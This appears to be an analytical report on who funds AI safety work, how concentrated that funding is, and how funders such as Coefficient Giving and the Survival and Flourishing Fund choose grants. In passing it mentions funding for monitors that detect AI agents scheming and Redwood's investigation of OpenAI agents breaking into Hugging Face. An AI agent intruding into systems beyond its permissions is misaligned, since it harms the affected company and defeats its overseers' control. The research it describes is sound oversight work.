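# Philanthropic funding of AI safety work and how politics changes what funders support

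## Who pays for AI safety work, and why private donors came first

AI safety work is research, policy work, advocacy and training that aims to reduce severe harm from advanced artificial intelligence, such as a system escaping its developers' control or helping somebody build a biological weapon. AI companies do some of this work. Much of the rest happens in non-profit organisations and university groups, where a large part of the funding comes from a handful of wealthy donors and the organisations that advise them. The biggest donors are Dustin Moskovitz, who co-founded Facebook and the software company Asana, and his wife, Cari Tuna, a former newspaper reporter. Because so few people fund so much of the field, their reasons for giving, including any political ones, matter a great deal.

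### What the money buys

In *Philanthropy at an Inflection Point*, a Stanford PACS interview, Tuna sorts the AI safety grants she and Moskovitz support into three purposes. Some fund journalism and tests of dangerous abilities such as hacking, which make it easier to see what the most capable AI systems can do. Others pay for safeguards, either technical (methods for detecting that a model is working against its developers' intentions) or political (think tanks that develop policy responses). The rest help bring people into the field, to work in government, universities or civil society.

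The largest cost is usually people's time, followed by computing power and office space. Alexander Berger runs Coefficient Giving, which advises Tuna and Moskovitz. In *Our Progress in 2024 and Plans for 2025*, Berger (2025) reports about $25 million in funding for better tests of AI agents, systems that carry out multi-step tasks on their own. The US and UK governments, OpenAI and Anthropic had already used some of those tests to check whether a model could help with cyberattacks or with creating a pandemic. Berger also describes MATS, a mentorship programme that trains more than 100 aspiring safety researchers a year.

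Founders Pledge lists a $63,000 grant to the EvalEval Coalition, a group of about 400 members who work on how to test AI models. The same model can get different scores on the same test because nobody records the testing conditions. The coalition built a common data format to fix this, and the grant pays for a public dashboard where policymakers can compare results.

Advocacy is harder to describe by example, since it runs from public education to lobbying, and US law treats those very differently.

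### Four sources of money

Private donors are the source that most of the field's independent organisations rely on. AI companies, governments and small individual donors also pay.

AI companies mostly pay for safety by employing their own researchers, but they also fund outsiders. In late 2023 Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI set up the AI Safety Fund through their industry body, the Frontier Model Forum, and several philanthropists joined them. According to the Frontier Model Forum's *Announcement of New AI Safety Fund Grantees*, the fund started with over $10 million, and a later round gave more than $5 million to 11 grantees chosen from over 100 proposals. One of the 11, Apollo Research, received money to build monitors for scheming (an AI agent covertly pursuing its own aims) that work without access to the model's internal workings.

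Governments began funding AI safety work at about the same time. The UK announced £100 million in April 2023 for a taskforce on advanced AI models, which later became the AI Security Institute. In the US, the National Science Foundation set aside $20 million for AI safety research over 2023 and 2024, though a quarter of that came from Coefficient Giving.

Small donors usually give through a pooled fund. The best known was the Long-Term Future Fund, which started in 2017 and made grants of roughly $5,000 to $200,000 to individuals and new projects. But about 40% of its money in 2022 came from Coefficient Giving, one of the largest donors. Its parent organisation, EA Funds, is now replacing it with a fund that has full-time staff, according to *EA Funds is launching the Transformative AI Fund* (2026). EA Funds' *Transformative AI Fund* lists technical research, policy analysis, forecasting,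 advocacy and training among the work the new fund will support.

The four sources overlap. OpenAI, for instance, has made a grant to a UK government body's programme for alignment research, which tries to make AI systems act as people intend. Philanthropists also support the programme. Anyone who adds up what each source claims to give will therefore count some of the money twice.

### Why private donors came first

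Coefficient Giving (2025), in the essay that announced its present name, gives an economic explanation. A company that makes its AI models more capable is rewarded soon, while the possible harm is uncertain, further off and falls largely on other people. The essay concludes that competing companies will therefore spend too little on safety. Outsiders cannot easily sell the missing work either. Someone who finds a good way to detect deceptive behaviour in AI models makes a great many people slightly safer but cannot charge them for it. Governments face a weaker version of the same problem, because even a large country captures only a small part of the worldwide benefit from the research it funds. Tuna adds that governments answer to voters and businesses to shareholders, while a donor can pay for work that may take decades to succeed.

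This argument comes from a funder explaining why funders are useful, and it is somewhat overstated. Companies have commercial reasons to work on safety, since a model that ignores instructions is hard to sell. In *Resilience in the age of AI*, an essay for the OpenAI Foundation, Zaremba says that AI companies already invest substantial resources in model safety and that independent institutions are still needed to evaluate the results. The argument that safety work lacks customers seems strongest for independent work, because few companies would pay an outsider to publish the flaws in their product, and fewer still would pay someone to argue for regulating it.

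The argument about governments fits the record less well. A purely structural obstacle would still have been there in 2023, yet the UK committed its £100 million within about five months of ChatGPT's release in November 2022. Before that, most governments seem not to have noticed the issue or not to have taken it seriously. This also limited university researchers, because they depend heavily on public grants and there were few for this subject.

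Coefficient Giving chooses causes by their importance, tractability (whether money can bring progress) and neglectedness (how little others already give). This leads it to look for fields that other funders have neglected, and AI safety was one of them in 2015. Holden Karnofsky, one of the organisation's founders, wrote in 2016 that he saw at least a 10% chance of transformative AI within 20 years. Tuna told Stanford PACS that she did not fully feel that urgency at the time, because she cared most about global health, but that she trusted the colleagues who did. The early money therefore depended partly on two very wealthy donors being willing to defer to their advisers.

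The neglectedness criterion also gives funders less reason to add money to work once others start funding it, other things being equal. A funder that follows it may shift its grants within AI safety for reasons that have nothing to do with politics.

### How the main funders appeared

Before 2015 the field consisted of a few small institutes, such as the Machine Intelligence Research Institute in Berkeley, that relied on gifts from individuals. In 2015 Elon Musk gave $10 million to the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit concerned with risks from powerful technologies.

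Coefficient Giving began making AI grants that same year. It grew out of a meeting between Tuna and Karnofsky, who then worked at the charity evaluator GiveWell. In *Our Story*, Moskovitz and Tuna recall that when they founded their foundation, Good Ventures, in 2011, they intended to give away most of their wealth and had no fixed idea of where it should go. Karnofsky told them about iodine deficiency, a leading cause of intellectual disability that iodised salt prevents cheaply, and they began to wonder how many similar problems existed. GiveWell and Good Ventures started a joint project to find out. The project took the name Open Philanthropy in 2014 and, according to GiveWell (2017), became independent in June 2017. One of its early AI grants also went to the Future of Life Institute. The machine-compiled entry in Longterm Wiki's *Future of Life Institute — Artificial Intelligence Risk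 Reduction* lists the grant as $1.2 million in August 2015.

Other funders followed over the next few years. Natalie Cargill, a barrister, founded Longview Philanthropy in 2018 to advise wealthy donors on where to give, and Coefficient Giving paid for some of its early operations. Jaan Tallinn, a co-founder of Skype, has financed the Survival and Flourishing Fund since 2019, and most of its grants go to work on reducing extreme risks from AI. The FTX Future Fund started and collapsed in 2022.

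Open Philanthropy had started to look for donors beyond its founding couple. Donors other than Good Ventures supplied about 15% of the money it raised or directed across all causes in 2024, and more than $200 million in 2025. On 18 November 2025 it renamed itself Coefficient Giving. Coefficient Giving's *The Story Behind Our New Name* (2025) describes its earlier role as mainly "outsourced staff for Good Ventures". Each of its programmes is now a fund that any large donor can join.

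So far, this has done little to broaden support for AI safety. The Chronicle of Philanthropy reported at the time of the renaming that outside donors had given more than $300 million over two years on the organisation's recommendation, mostly to global health.

The newest large funder is the OpenAI Foundation, the non-profit that controls OpenAI and owns a large stake in it. It had little recent history as a donor. Its expenses fell from $51 million in 2018 to $3.3 million in 2019, when OpenAI moved its operations into a for-profit subsidiary, according to tax filings cited in The Next Web's *The OpenAI Foundation plans to spend at least $1 billion this year*. A restructuring in late 2025 gave the foundation access to far more money. That December, it announced $40.5 million for community non-profits, for purposes such as AI literacy (Fortune, 2026).

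In March 2026 Taylor, chair of the OpenAI Foundation's board, wrote in *Update on the OpenAI Foundation* that the foundation expected to invest a much larger sum, at least $1 billion, over the following year. That sum covers curing diseases, the economic effects of AI, community programmes and a programme called AI resilience. A few months later Zaremba, who heads the resilience programme, wrote that it was finalising more than $130 million in grants. Even those grants are spread across biosecurity, cybersecurity, the effects of AI on young people and the safety of AI models. The $1 billion figure is therefore a poor guide to how much AI safety organisations will receive.

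### From a donor to a grantee

The donors, Moskovitz and Tuna, typically give through the couple's foundation, Good Ventures, a legal body that holds money to be given away and has no staff of its own. Employees of Coefficient Giving, the adviser, look for promising projects, investigate them and recommend grants. The organisation that spends the money is the grantee.

Redwood Research, a non-profit that does technical safety research, is one such grantee. Stan (2026) reports in *AI safety's funding wave is waiting on the AI IPOs* that Redwood runs on a $36 million grant and that Coefficient Giving funds it. In 2026 Redwood investigated how OpenAI's AI agents had broken into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. It helps if the funder of this kind of investigation is not the company being investigated.

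Good Ventures is only one of the bodies that can pay a grant Coefficient Giving recommends. US tax law offers several forms, and most of them are either charities under section 501(c)(3) of the tax code or close relatives:

- A public charity is a 501(c)(3) organisation with broad support from many donors or from the public.
- A private foundation is a 501(c)(3) organisation that usually gets its money from one donor or family, and it works under stricter rules.
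- A 501(c)(4) organisation is a non-profit that may lobby without the limits placed on charities and may do some election work, but its donors cannot deduct their gifts from their taxes.
- A donor-advised fund is an account at a public charity into which a donor gives irrevocably and from which the donor later recommends grants.

According to Coefficient Giving's *Our Structure*, the bodies that award its recommended grants include a public charity, donor-advised funds, a 501(c)(4) organisation and the Good Ventures Foundation. The employees who investigate grants work for a separate limited liability company. The organisation, then called Open Philanthropy, explained that it chose this arrangement, despite losing a tax deduction on its running costs, so that its staff could freely spend time on investments and 501(c)(4) groups as well as ordinary charities.

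The donors and their advisers are legally separate, but less so in practice. Tuna chairs the company's board and Moskovitz sits on it, alongside Berger and GiveWell's co-founder Elie Hassenfeld. Open Philanthropy's *Governance*, an earlier account of the structure, states that the couple accounted for most of the grantmaking and covered the operating costs. Tuna says she wants the people with the deepest understanding to set the direction, and the early AI grants suggest she means it. But the donors can overrule their advisers, and a grantee may have no contact with the people whose change of mind ends its grant.

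### A smaller total or a different mix

The claim under test is that funders move money away from long-term safety work when political attention goes elsewhere. Political attention means how much time and priority officials, parties and the press give to an issue, whether or not they favour action on it. The claim could mean that funders give less to AI safety overall, or that they give as much as before, or more, but spend it on different things. Evidence for one of these readings often doesn't support the other.

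Suppose funders give $100 million in one year, $60 million for technical research and $40 million for policy work. The next year they give $150 million, and policy work again gets $40 million. Policy's share has dropped from 40% to about 27%, though policy groups together have as much money as before. If policy work had received $25 million instead, the total would still have been $150 million, but some of those groups would have closed.

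In June 2024, *An update from Good Ventures* announced that the funder would leave a handful of sub-causes that made up less than 5% of its annual grantmaking. It generally planned to keep increasing its grants in its existing areas. The decision was bad news for organisations in the sub-causes it was leaving, but it would hardly have shown up in a chart of total giving.

Berger's review of 2024 announces a call for technical research proposals worth at least $40 million, after roughly $50 million of commitments to such research in all of 2024. He gives two reasons for the expansion. More capable models had made it possible to test predicted risks by experiment, and he thought his organisation had expanded its technical grants too slowly, because it had struggled to hire senior staff and had been disappointed by earlier results. The review also says policymakers were less interested in AI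 safety than in 2023. California's governor vetoed a safety bill, and much-discussed talks in the US Senate led to no meaningful legislation. Berger does not give these setbacks as a reason for funding more technical research, and his organisation's policy team opened its first public call for proposals the same year.

Coefficient Giving's public grants database generally left out grants that it recommended to donors other than Good Ventures, and Berger warned in 2025 that the database gave an increasingly inaccurate picture of the organisation's work. When the organisation was renamed that November, it replaced the database with separate lists of featured grants for each fund. If a kind of work disappears from those lists, the funder may have stopped paying for it, or another donor may have taken over the funding.

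## How much money there is and how concentrated it is

There is no official total for AI safety philanthropy. The main funders' reported and planned giving adds up to roughly half a billion dollars for 2025 and perhaps $1.7 billion for 2026. About three-quarters of the 2025 money passed through Coefficient Giving. The 2026 total is much less certain because about a third of it comes from outside guesses about two funders.

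### The main funders in 2025 and 2026

In the table, a "reported" figure comes from the funder or its staff, and for 2026 that includes stated plans. An "estimated" figure is somebody's inference from partial information. An "extrapolated" figure assumes that a recent trend will continue.

| Funder | 2025 | Expected for 2026 | Caution |
|---|---|---|---|
| Coefficient Giving | $351 million (reported); about $400 million (estimated from published grants) | Over $1 billion (reported) | Counts multi-year commitments in full; policy grants may be extra |
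| Longview Philanthropy | Over $60 million (reported) | About $350 million (extrapolated) | The 2025 figure probably includes work on nuclear weapons |
| OpenAI Foundation | Little or nothing (estimated) | About $250 million (estimated) | No published figure for AI safety alone |
| Macroscopic Ventures | About $30 million (estimated) | Up to $100 million (reported) | Includes investments and other causes |
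| Survival and Flourishing Fund | $35 million (reported) | $20–40 million (reported) | Includes other causes |

Smaller funders add perhaps $30 million for 2025. They include Schmidt Sciences, which is Eric and Wendy Schmidt's science foundation, and the AI Safety Tactical Opportunities Fund, which pools donors' money for urgent grants.

Coefficient Giving's funding matters most, and its forecasts for 2026 varied considerably. In March, its *2025 Letter from the CEO* (2026) warned that AI giving might not rise dramatically that year because some teams would spend their time helping to start new organisations. A later Coefficient Giving job page, *GCR Grantmakers and Senior Generalists*, forecast around $1 billion for AI and biosecurity together. More than $100 million of that was expected to go to biosecurity, leaving less than about $900 million for AI. Luke Muehlhauser, who leads the organisation's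 AI policy team, was more optimistic that spring. His *AI safety is extremely bottlenecked on grantmakers* (2026) forecast about $1 billion in AI grants from Good Ventures alone, plus money from dozens of other donors.

The higher forecast now looks right. In late summer, Coefficient Giving's *We're Urgently Scaling Our Work on AI and Biosecurity* reported AI commitments of $168 million in 2024 and $351 million in 2025, with over $1 billion on track for 2026. AI commitments in August alone were $352 million, about as much as in all of 2025. Biosecurity commitments, counted separately, were more than $150 million so far in 2026.

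These figures are commitments, and grantees will spend some of the money over several years. Epoch AI, which publishes data on AI progress, has a $68 million grant for three years, and Redwood Research is due to get more than $70 million over two. The two grants add about $138 million to total new commitments but only about $58 million to what the organisations can spend in a typical year. The jump from 2025 to 2026 may therefore overstate how fast the field's budgets are growing.

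Good Ventures and its founders can probably afford this pace for a long time. Forbes India's *Change agents* put Moskovitz's personal fortune at $11 billion, with about $10 billion more already in the foundation. A billion dollars a year is roughly 5% of the combined total, though the couple also fund global health and other causes.

The 2026 figure for Longview, about $350 million, is much less reliable. It comes from doubling the half-year rise in Longview's published running total for grants to reduce AI risk, which went from $89 million at the end of 2025 to $266 million in June 2026. One or two very large grants could account for that rise, in which case doubling it would not be a sound way to estimate the full year.

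The $89 million starting figure is also hard to square with Longview's annual giving. Longview gave over $60 million in 2025, more than twice its 2024 figure, so those two years alone could account for nearly all of the $89 million, yet the running total goes back to 2018. Either the annual figures include a fair amount of work outside AI, or Longview was slow to update the total and some of the apparent rise in 2026 happened earlier, or both.

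The $250 million figure for the OpenAI Foundation is a guess at how much of its planned $1 billion will go to AI safety. Its first AI resilience grants total about half of the $250 million, but not all of them are for AI safety. Its earlier giving is little help in estimating the AI safety share. According to Observer's *Bret Taylor Leads OpenAI Foundation’s $1B Drive for A.I. Safety and Health* (2026), it paid out about $7.6 million in 2024, including $1 million for an AI safety fund and $950,000 for research at Berkeley on controlling AI systems more capable than people.

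Macroscopic Ventures, a Swiss non-profit founded in 2019, focuses on the misuse of AI, conflict between advanced AI systems and the welfare of AI systems. The $30 million for 2025 comes from the *Macroscopic Ventures* entry in a forum's encyclopaedia. The 2026 figure overstates the organisation's philanthropic funding for AI safety by an unknown amount, since its profile on the job site Idealist describes investments as well as grants and lists animals among its causes.

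The Survival and Flourishing Fund (SFF) has the best-documented figure because it publishes its recommendations grant by grant. Its *SFF-2025 S-Process Recommendations Announcement* gives an expected payout of $34.92 million, including nearly $10 million in matching pledges that Jaan Tallinn pays only if other donors also give. Judging by what the recipients do, about $29 million of the round went to AI and most of the rest to biosecurity. SFF expects to distribute $20–40 million in 2026, but that range includes new rounds for climate change, animal welfare and human enhancement.

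### Why estimates for the same year disagree

The largest disagreements come from definitions. Coefficient Giving reports that its technical safety team gave $157 million in 2025, and its policy team moved more than $140 million, according to the job page. Counting only technical research captures less than half of the organisation's AI total. It also shows faster growth, since technical grants more than tripled from $46 million in 2024 while the wider AI portfolio roughly doubled.

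The $351 million may or may not include the policy team's grants. Coefficient Giving describes the sum as "technical AI safety, security, and fieldbuilding work", which doesn't obviously cover policy. If policy grants are separate, the organisation gave around $490 million to AI safety in 2025. The $400 million estimate from published grants doesn't settle the question, because it omits unpublished grants and includes a fund that isn't only for AI.

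Regranting, by contrast, inflates totals when the same money is counted twice. If a donor gives $10 million to a fund, which then grants it to research groups, adding the two grants gives a total of $20 million, though the researchers received only $10 million. Lightcone Commons, a new grant programme, expects to distribute about $20 million in its first round. Its initial backers include Tallinn and Moskovitz, so some of that money may also appear in totals for their other giving.

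A grant from one funder to another is double-counted only to the extent that the recipient passes the money on. Open Philanthropy lists a grant of almost $16 million to Longview in October 2024 for general support. Any part of it that paid salaries would be counted only once, but it still matters for judging independence, because it means that one of the field's largest funders has relied partly on another.

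Outsiders cannot see some grants. Longview Philanthropy's *Frontier AI Fund* describes a private fund that paid $11.1 million to 18 organisations between December 2024 and September 2025. Longview offers the full list of grants only to people who might give more than $100,000. Much of its other giving happens through private advice to individual donors, who don't have to publish anything.

Funding totals that leave out some funders can show a fall when giving actually rose. *Historical EA funding data* seemed to show that giving in effective altruism, a movement that tries to work out how to do the most good with limited resources, fell between 2023 and 2024. In a discussion of the data, a commenter said that a broader count, which added Founders Pledge, Longview, Macroscopic and many smaller organisations, found an increase. That comparison covers all causes, but a count of AI safety money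 could get the trend wrong for the same reason.

Even a single funder's published figures can differ. Survival and Flourishing Fund's *SFF Grant & Application Announcements* lists two grant rounds for 2024, worth $19.86 million and $4.1 million, or about $24 million in total. A copy of the fund's homepage in Longterm Wiki gives $41 million for the same year. Some of the difference may be grants outside the regular rounds, since the fund also set up a committee in 2024 to make grants on its own initiative.

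### The comparison with climate giving

Coefficient Giving's *AI Safety and Security Need More Funders* (October 2025) estimated that philanthropic funding for climate change was $9–15 billion in 2023, about 20 times what AI safety received in 2024. That ratio implies that AI safety received roughly $450–750 million.

That is hard to reconcile with the funders' own figures. Coefficient Giving committed $168 million to AI in 2024, Longview directed less than $30 million, and the Survival and Flourishing Fund gave between $24 million and $41 million. Together, these come to at most about $240 million. Climate philanthropy would have been about 38 to 63 times that total.

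Policy grants, smaller funders and unpublished gifts would account for part of the gap. Coefficient Giving may know of many gifts that outsiders don't, because it advises more than 20 individual donors in the field. But the essay doesn't break down its estimate, so I wouldn't rely much on the factor of 20.

The comparison is also out of date. If climate giving stayed at its 2023 level and AI safety giving reaches $1.7 billion in 2026, climate giving will be between five and nine times as large. The ratio doesn't show whether either cause has enough money, because the two problems may need very different amounts.

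### Measuring concentration

Economists often measure how concentrated a market is with the Herfindahl-Hirschman index, and the same formula works for funders. This concentration index is the sum of the squared shares of all funders:

H = s₁² + s₂² + … + sₙ²

Here s₁ is the first funder's share of the total, s₂ is the second funder's, and so on. If one funder gives everything, H is 1. If n funders give equal amounts, each share is 1/n, so H is n × (1/n)², or 1/n. With four equal funders, for example, H is 0.25. The effective number of funders is 1/H, the number of equal-sized funders that would produce the same concentration.

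Here is the calculation for 2025, using the $400 million estimate for Coefficient Giving and leaving out the OpenAI Foundation:

| Funder | Giving in 2025 | Share | Share squared |
|---|---|---|---|
| Coefficient Giving | $400 million | 0.762 | 0.580 |
| Longview Philanthropy | $60 million | 0.114 | 0.013 |
| Survival and Flourishing Fund | $35 million | 0.067 | 0.004 |
| Macroscopic Ventures | $30 million | 0.057 | 0.003 |
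| Total | $525 million | 1 | 0.60 |

An index of 0.60 means funding is as concentrated as it would be with about 1.7 equal-sized funders. Almost all of the index comes from Coefficient Giving's share, because squaring the shares makes small ones count for very little. Splitting Longview into two equal organisations would barely change the index.

The uncertainty about Coefficient Giving's total matters more, but not enough to change the conclusion. Its reported $351 million gives an index of 0.57, or 1.8 effective funders. If that figure excludes policy grants and the true total is about $490 million, the index is 0.65, or 1.5 effective funders. Adding $30 million from small funders to the original calculation brings the number of effective funders to about 1.9.

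Funding could become either more or less concentrated in 2026. The scenarios below use $1 billion for Coefficient Giving, $100 million for Macroscopic and $30 million for the Survival and Flourishing Fund, and vary only the two least certain figures. The 2025 figure to compare them with is 1.8 effective funders, because both years then use Coefficient Giving's own count.

| Scenario for 2026 | Concentration index | Effective funders |
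|---|---|---|
| Longview gives $350 million, OpenAI Foundation $250 million | 0.40 | 2.5 |
| Longview gives $350 million, OpenAI Foundation nothing | 0.52 | 1.9 |
| Longview gives $60 million, OpenAI Foundation $250 million | 0.52 | 1.9 |
| Longview gives $60 million, OpenAI Foundation nothing | 0.72 | 1.4 |

Funding becomes clearly less concentrated only if both guesses are about right. If one is completely wrong, concentration hardly changes, and if both are, the field will depend on Coefficient Giving more than before, despite having far more money. These two bad cases are deliberately extreme, because Longview has probably passed $60 million already and the OpenAI Foundation is unlikely to give nothing.

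I have counted Coefficient Giving as one funder, although it advises donors who could, in principle, ignore its recommendations. Counting those donors separately would lower the index, but donors who follow the same advice may make the same mistakes. I think it's better to count by adviser when judging whose opinions shape the field, and by donor when judging what happens if somebody's fortune collapses.

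Regranting distorts the concentration index as well as the total. When Coefficient Giving's money is also counted under an intermediary's name, the intermediary looks like another independent funder, and the field looks less concentrated than it is.

### Could anyone replace the main funder?

Jack Lewars, who advises large donors and wants the field to have several major funders, proposes a different test. He asks whether another funder could become a grantee's majority funder if its main one withdrew. He thinks the answer is often no for organisations that Coefficient Giving supports, in AI safety and other causes.

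The test can show that an organisation depends on a single funder when an index for the whole field does not. For example, two hypothetical organisations, Harbour and Ridge, might each spend $10 million a year, with one funder paying for all of Harbour and another for all of Ridge. If they made up the whole field, its index would be 0.5, or two effective funders. But each organisation would have an index of 1 and would lose all its funding if its funder left.

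Now suppose that each funder gives $5 million to each organisation. The field's index is still 0.5, and each organisation's budget also has an index of 0.5. If one funder leaves, both organisations lose half their income but probably survive.

Conversely, a small group with ten equal donors has an index of 0.1 and may be quite safe even in a field where one funder supplies 90% of the money.

In the version of Lewars's test where both funders support both organisations, if one funder leaves, the other automatically becomes the majority funder because nobody else is left, even if it doesn't replace the lost money. A more useful test is whether somebody could supply more than half of the organisation's original budget.

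Redwood's new grant is worth about $35 million a year, as much as the Survival and Flourishing Fund expected to give all its grantees together in the 2025 round. If Redwood's annual budget is about the size of the grant, a new majority funder would have to give it more than $17.5 million a year. The largest award on the Survival and Flourishing Fund's 2025 list was about $2 million, to the AI Futures Project. An award of that size would make the fund the majority funder only of an organisation that spends less than about $4 million a year.

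Longview could probably manage it if the 2026 extrapolation is right, but more than a quarter of its 2025 giving would have had to go to one organisation. The OpenAI Foundation certainly has enough money, but Redwood has investigated OpenAI's agents and so might not want most of its income to come from that foundation.

According to Coefficient Giving, many of its top grantees want less than half of their money to come from any one source, such as Good Ventures. This can work like a matching offer, since each extra dollar from another donor lets the grantee accept about one more from Good Ventures.

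Some grantees can diversify their funding, but there isn't enough other money for all of them to do so. In the 2025 calculation, Coefficient Giving gave $400 million and the other three funders gave $125 million. Even if all of the other funders' money went to groups that Coefficient Giving also supports, it could match only $125 million of Coefficient Giving's grants. The remaining $275 million would have to go to organisations that get most of their philanthropic money from Coefficient Giving, unless smaller donors filled the gap.

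## How funders decide which projects get money

A typical Coefficient Giving grant now needs two employees to agree, and the organisation has approved at least one multimillion-dollar grant in under two weeks. The Survival and Flourishing Fund takes six to eight months to complete a round and uses a computer program to combine the opinions of about a dozen outside evaluators. Some smaller schemes let one trusted person approve a grant in about a week. Donors can refuse grants under any of these systems, but they probably have more influence by choosing the evaluators and which subjects to fund.

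### From an idea to a grant at Coefficient Giving

Coefficient Giving makes some grants in response to applications, often submitted through a public call. Applicants to its *Request for Proposals* on AI governance, which closed in January 2026, first submitted an expression of interest, a short outline of their plans. Other grants are renewals for existing grantees. Staff also sometimes identify an organisation they think should exist, look for a founder and help that person start it. The AI policy team has moved towards this approach because it hadn't received good applications for many of the gaps it saw. It closed one of its public calls to free up staff time for this work.

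A grantmaker then investigates the project and often suggests changes to it. For a renewal, the grantmaker can use the results of earlier grants and private information from the grantee.

The grantmaker must judge whether the project clears the funding bar, the lowest expected benefit per dollar at which the organisation will make a grant. A project can do some good and still fall below the bar. The bar also applies to each additional dollar, so a group that asks for $3 million may get $2 million because the last million would achieve too little to clear it.

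Political judgement affects funding decisions even if nobody intends it to. Suppose a group wants $1 million to draft an AI safety law. The grantmaker thinks the law would produce 1,000 units of benefit if it passed and gives it a 10% chance of passing, so the expected benefit is 100 units. After an election, the chance drops to 4% and the expected benefit to 40 units. If the grantmaker requires at least 60 units per million dollars, they would recommend the project before the election and reject it afterwards, even though neither their politics nor the donor's had changed. Nobody can measure these chances precisely, so two careful grantmakers may disagree about the same project.

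The next step is approval. Coefficient Giving says a typical grant now needs active sign-off from only one person besides the investigator. Its example of a quick decision is a $10 million grant to Jacob Tsimerman, a Fields Medal-winning mathematician who is founding an institute to bring mathematicians into AI safety. Staff approved the grant 12 days after first talking to him. Most grants probably take longer, since Coefficient Giving chose this one to illustrate its speed.

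Good Ventures can still reject a grant, but it has no staff to repeat the grantmakers' investigation, so it probably influences funding mostly through what grantmakers expect it to accept. Grantmakers have little reason to spend weeks on a project if they know the donor has ruled out the subject, as Good Ventures did with several subjects in 2024. The donor's views can therefore stop a project before anyone applies.

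### Are there too few grantmakers?

In May 2026 Coefficient Giving was trying to hire more than ten grantmakers and generalists. It described people, not money, as its biggest bottleneck and said that each grantmaker was responsible for an average of at least $10 million a year (Coefficient Giving, 2026). The head of its AI policy team expected a new AI grantmaker to give away more than that, probably over $30 million in the first year. At $30 million each, giving away $1 billion in a year would take more than 30 grantmakers. He warned that hiring one fewer person would usually leave the money unspent for another year. The organisation extended its application deadline by a week because too few people had applied.

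A commenter who has evaluated grants for SFF found this hard to believe. He named five organisations that he thought could each use another $10 million well, including MATS, a training programme for safety researchers. SFF takes on temporary evaluators who investigate for a month or two and then direct millions of dollars. He argued that if they do this well, Coefficient Giving should be able to do it too, and that if they do it badly, SFF should stop.

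The policy head replied that a good organisation can be short of money for several reasons:

- It wants to rely less on Coefficient Giving, and money from other donors is scarcer.
- Its extra plans would do some good but fall below the funding bar.
- It found new uses for money soon after its last grant, and staff can't re-examine every grantee every few months.
- Its renewal is waiting for somebody to investigate it.

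He added that his team would probably spend most of its new staff time on strategy and finding founders, which takes far more work per dollar than answering applications.

This reply supports only part of the original claim. More grantmakers would shorten the queue and allow more frequent reviews, but they wouldn't help an organisation that needs a different donor or whose plans don't meet the funder's standard. The shortage of grantmakers also results partly from how Coefficient Giving chooses to work. It could probably give out more money with the same staff if it spent less time creating organisations, though some of the gaps it has identified would then remain unfilled.

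Commenters also argued about who could get one of these jobs. A colleague of the policy head had apparently said the organisation needed people with about six years of experience. The policy head disagreed and listed four people his team had hired early in their careers, but admitted that it couldn't take on many more beginners without more managers. Another commenter responded that all four had gone to Harvard or Oxford. If so, the people who investigate much of the field's funding come from a rather narrow background, and they may share assumptions about politics as well as AI.

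One critic thought the organisation's past grant to OpenAI looked bad in hindsight. He wanted the organisation to explain publicly what had gone wrong before it absorbed more of the field's talent.

### Faster decisions and bigger grants

By late summer Coefficient Giving was giving money away much faster, though it still described staff time as its main constraint. Besides cutting sign-offs, it shortened investigations and dropped steps that caused delay, especially for grants clearly above its bar for funding. It encouraged its strongest grantees to ask for more money, including for computing power and higher salaries. It was also hiring and had found a new head for its policy work in Washington.

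Grants also became larger. Coefficient Giving approved $160 million for Resolution, a new alignment research organisation led by Geoffrey Irving, which is its largest AI safety grant so far. Most of its grants above $20 million for AI safety, biosecurity and related risks date from 2026. Large grants help when there are too few grantmakers, because investigating one $160 million project probably takes less work than investigating sixteen $10 million ones. But one misjudgement can waste far more money.

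Coefficient Giving wants organisations to grow quickly, mainly because it thinks AI that transforms society may arrive within a few years and because it expects a wave of new philanthropic money. Organisations need time to hire and plan, so it wants them to grow before that money arrives.

Having fewer checks does little harm when a project is obviously good, but it matters more when a project is controversial, such as a campaign for a law that one party opposes. Under a longer procedure, several people might notice a political risk or block a good project because it made them nervous. With one sign-off, more depends on which colleague reviews the grant.

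Coefficient Giving also wants more people to start organisations, and in September 2026 it launched *Project Tailwind*, a call for founders of ambitious AI safety projects. Astral Codex Ten, a blog whose author also evaluates grants for SFF, quotes the terms as up to $2 million to develop an idea and up to $20 million to build an organisation, with more for teams with a strong record. The programme uses talent scouts, pays a bounty for referring successful founders and holds pitch days with other organisations.

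Tailwind staff have published a list of initiatives they would like to see. Founders can propose other ideas, but those whose plans are on the list presumably have less persuading to do. The staff's views about what the field lacks therefore affect which organisations people try to start, as well as which ones get grants.

### How the S-process divides money

SFF leaves most of the evaluation to people outside the organisation. It calls them recommenders, and its method the S-process, short for "simulation process".

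An applicant to the Survival and Flourishing Fund usually needs a small early grant, called a Speculation Grant, before the fund's recommenders will consider it. The recommenders can consider an application without one, but more than 95% of the applications evaluated in past rounds had one. The fund also excludes some charities on openly political grounds, as it can recommend grants to charities in any country except those considered adversaries of the United States.

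Twelve recommenders took part in 2025. They read applications, discuss them with each other and talk to some applicants. For each applicant they evaluate, they draw a curve that shows how much good they think the next dollar would do, given how much the applicant already has. In the 2021 round they set the curve with three numbers: the value of the first dollar, the amount beyond which more money would be useless, and how sharply the curve bends in between.

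The program then simulates the recommenders spending the donor's money. In 2021, they took turns allocating $1,000 at a time to whichever applicant would benefit most from it according to their own curves. The donor, Jaan Tallinn, decides how much money to entrust to each recommender. He draws curves for this too, because he may value a recommender's first few choices more than the later ones.

In this simplified example, a funder has $400,000 to give away, and two recommenders, Ana and Ben, are considering a policy group and a research lab. The table shows how much good they think each dollar would do at each organization, in arbitrary units.

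| Money to the applicant | Ana on the policy group | Ana on the lab | Ben on the policy group | Ben on the lab |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First $100,000 | 10 | 6 | 0 | 9 |
| Second $100,000 | 8 | 4 | 0 | 7 |
| Third $100,000 | 3 | 2 | 0 | 2 |

Suppose the donor gives Ana and Ben $200,000 each, and they take turns spending $100,000 at a time. Ana first funds the policy group, and Ben funds the lab. On her second turn, Ana values a second $100,000 for the policy group at 8 and a second $100,000 for the lab at 4, so she chooses the policy group again. Ben chooses the lab again, and each applicant ends up with $200,000.

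If the donor trusts Ben more and gives him $300,000, Ana can spend only $100,000. She gives it to the policy group and Ben gives everything to the lab, so the policy group's income falls by half.

If the donor instead gives Ana $300,000 and Ben $100,000, the result is the same as with equal budgets. Once the policy group has $200,000 and the lab has $100,000, Ana values the next dollar to the policy group at 3 and to the lab at 4, so her last $100,000 goes to the lab. Giving more money to a funder who favors policy work helps the policy group only as long as she prefers that group to her other options.

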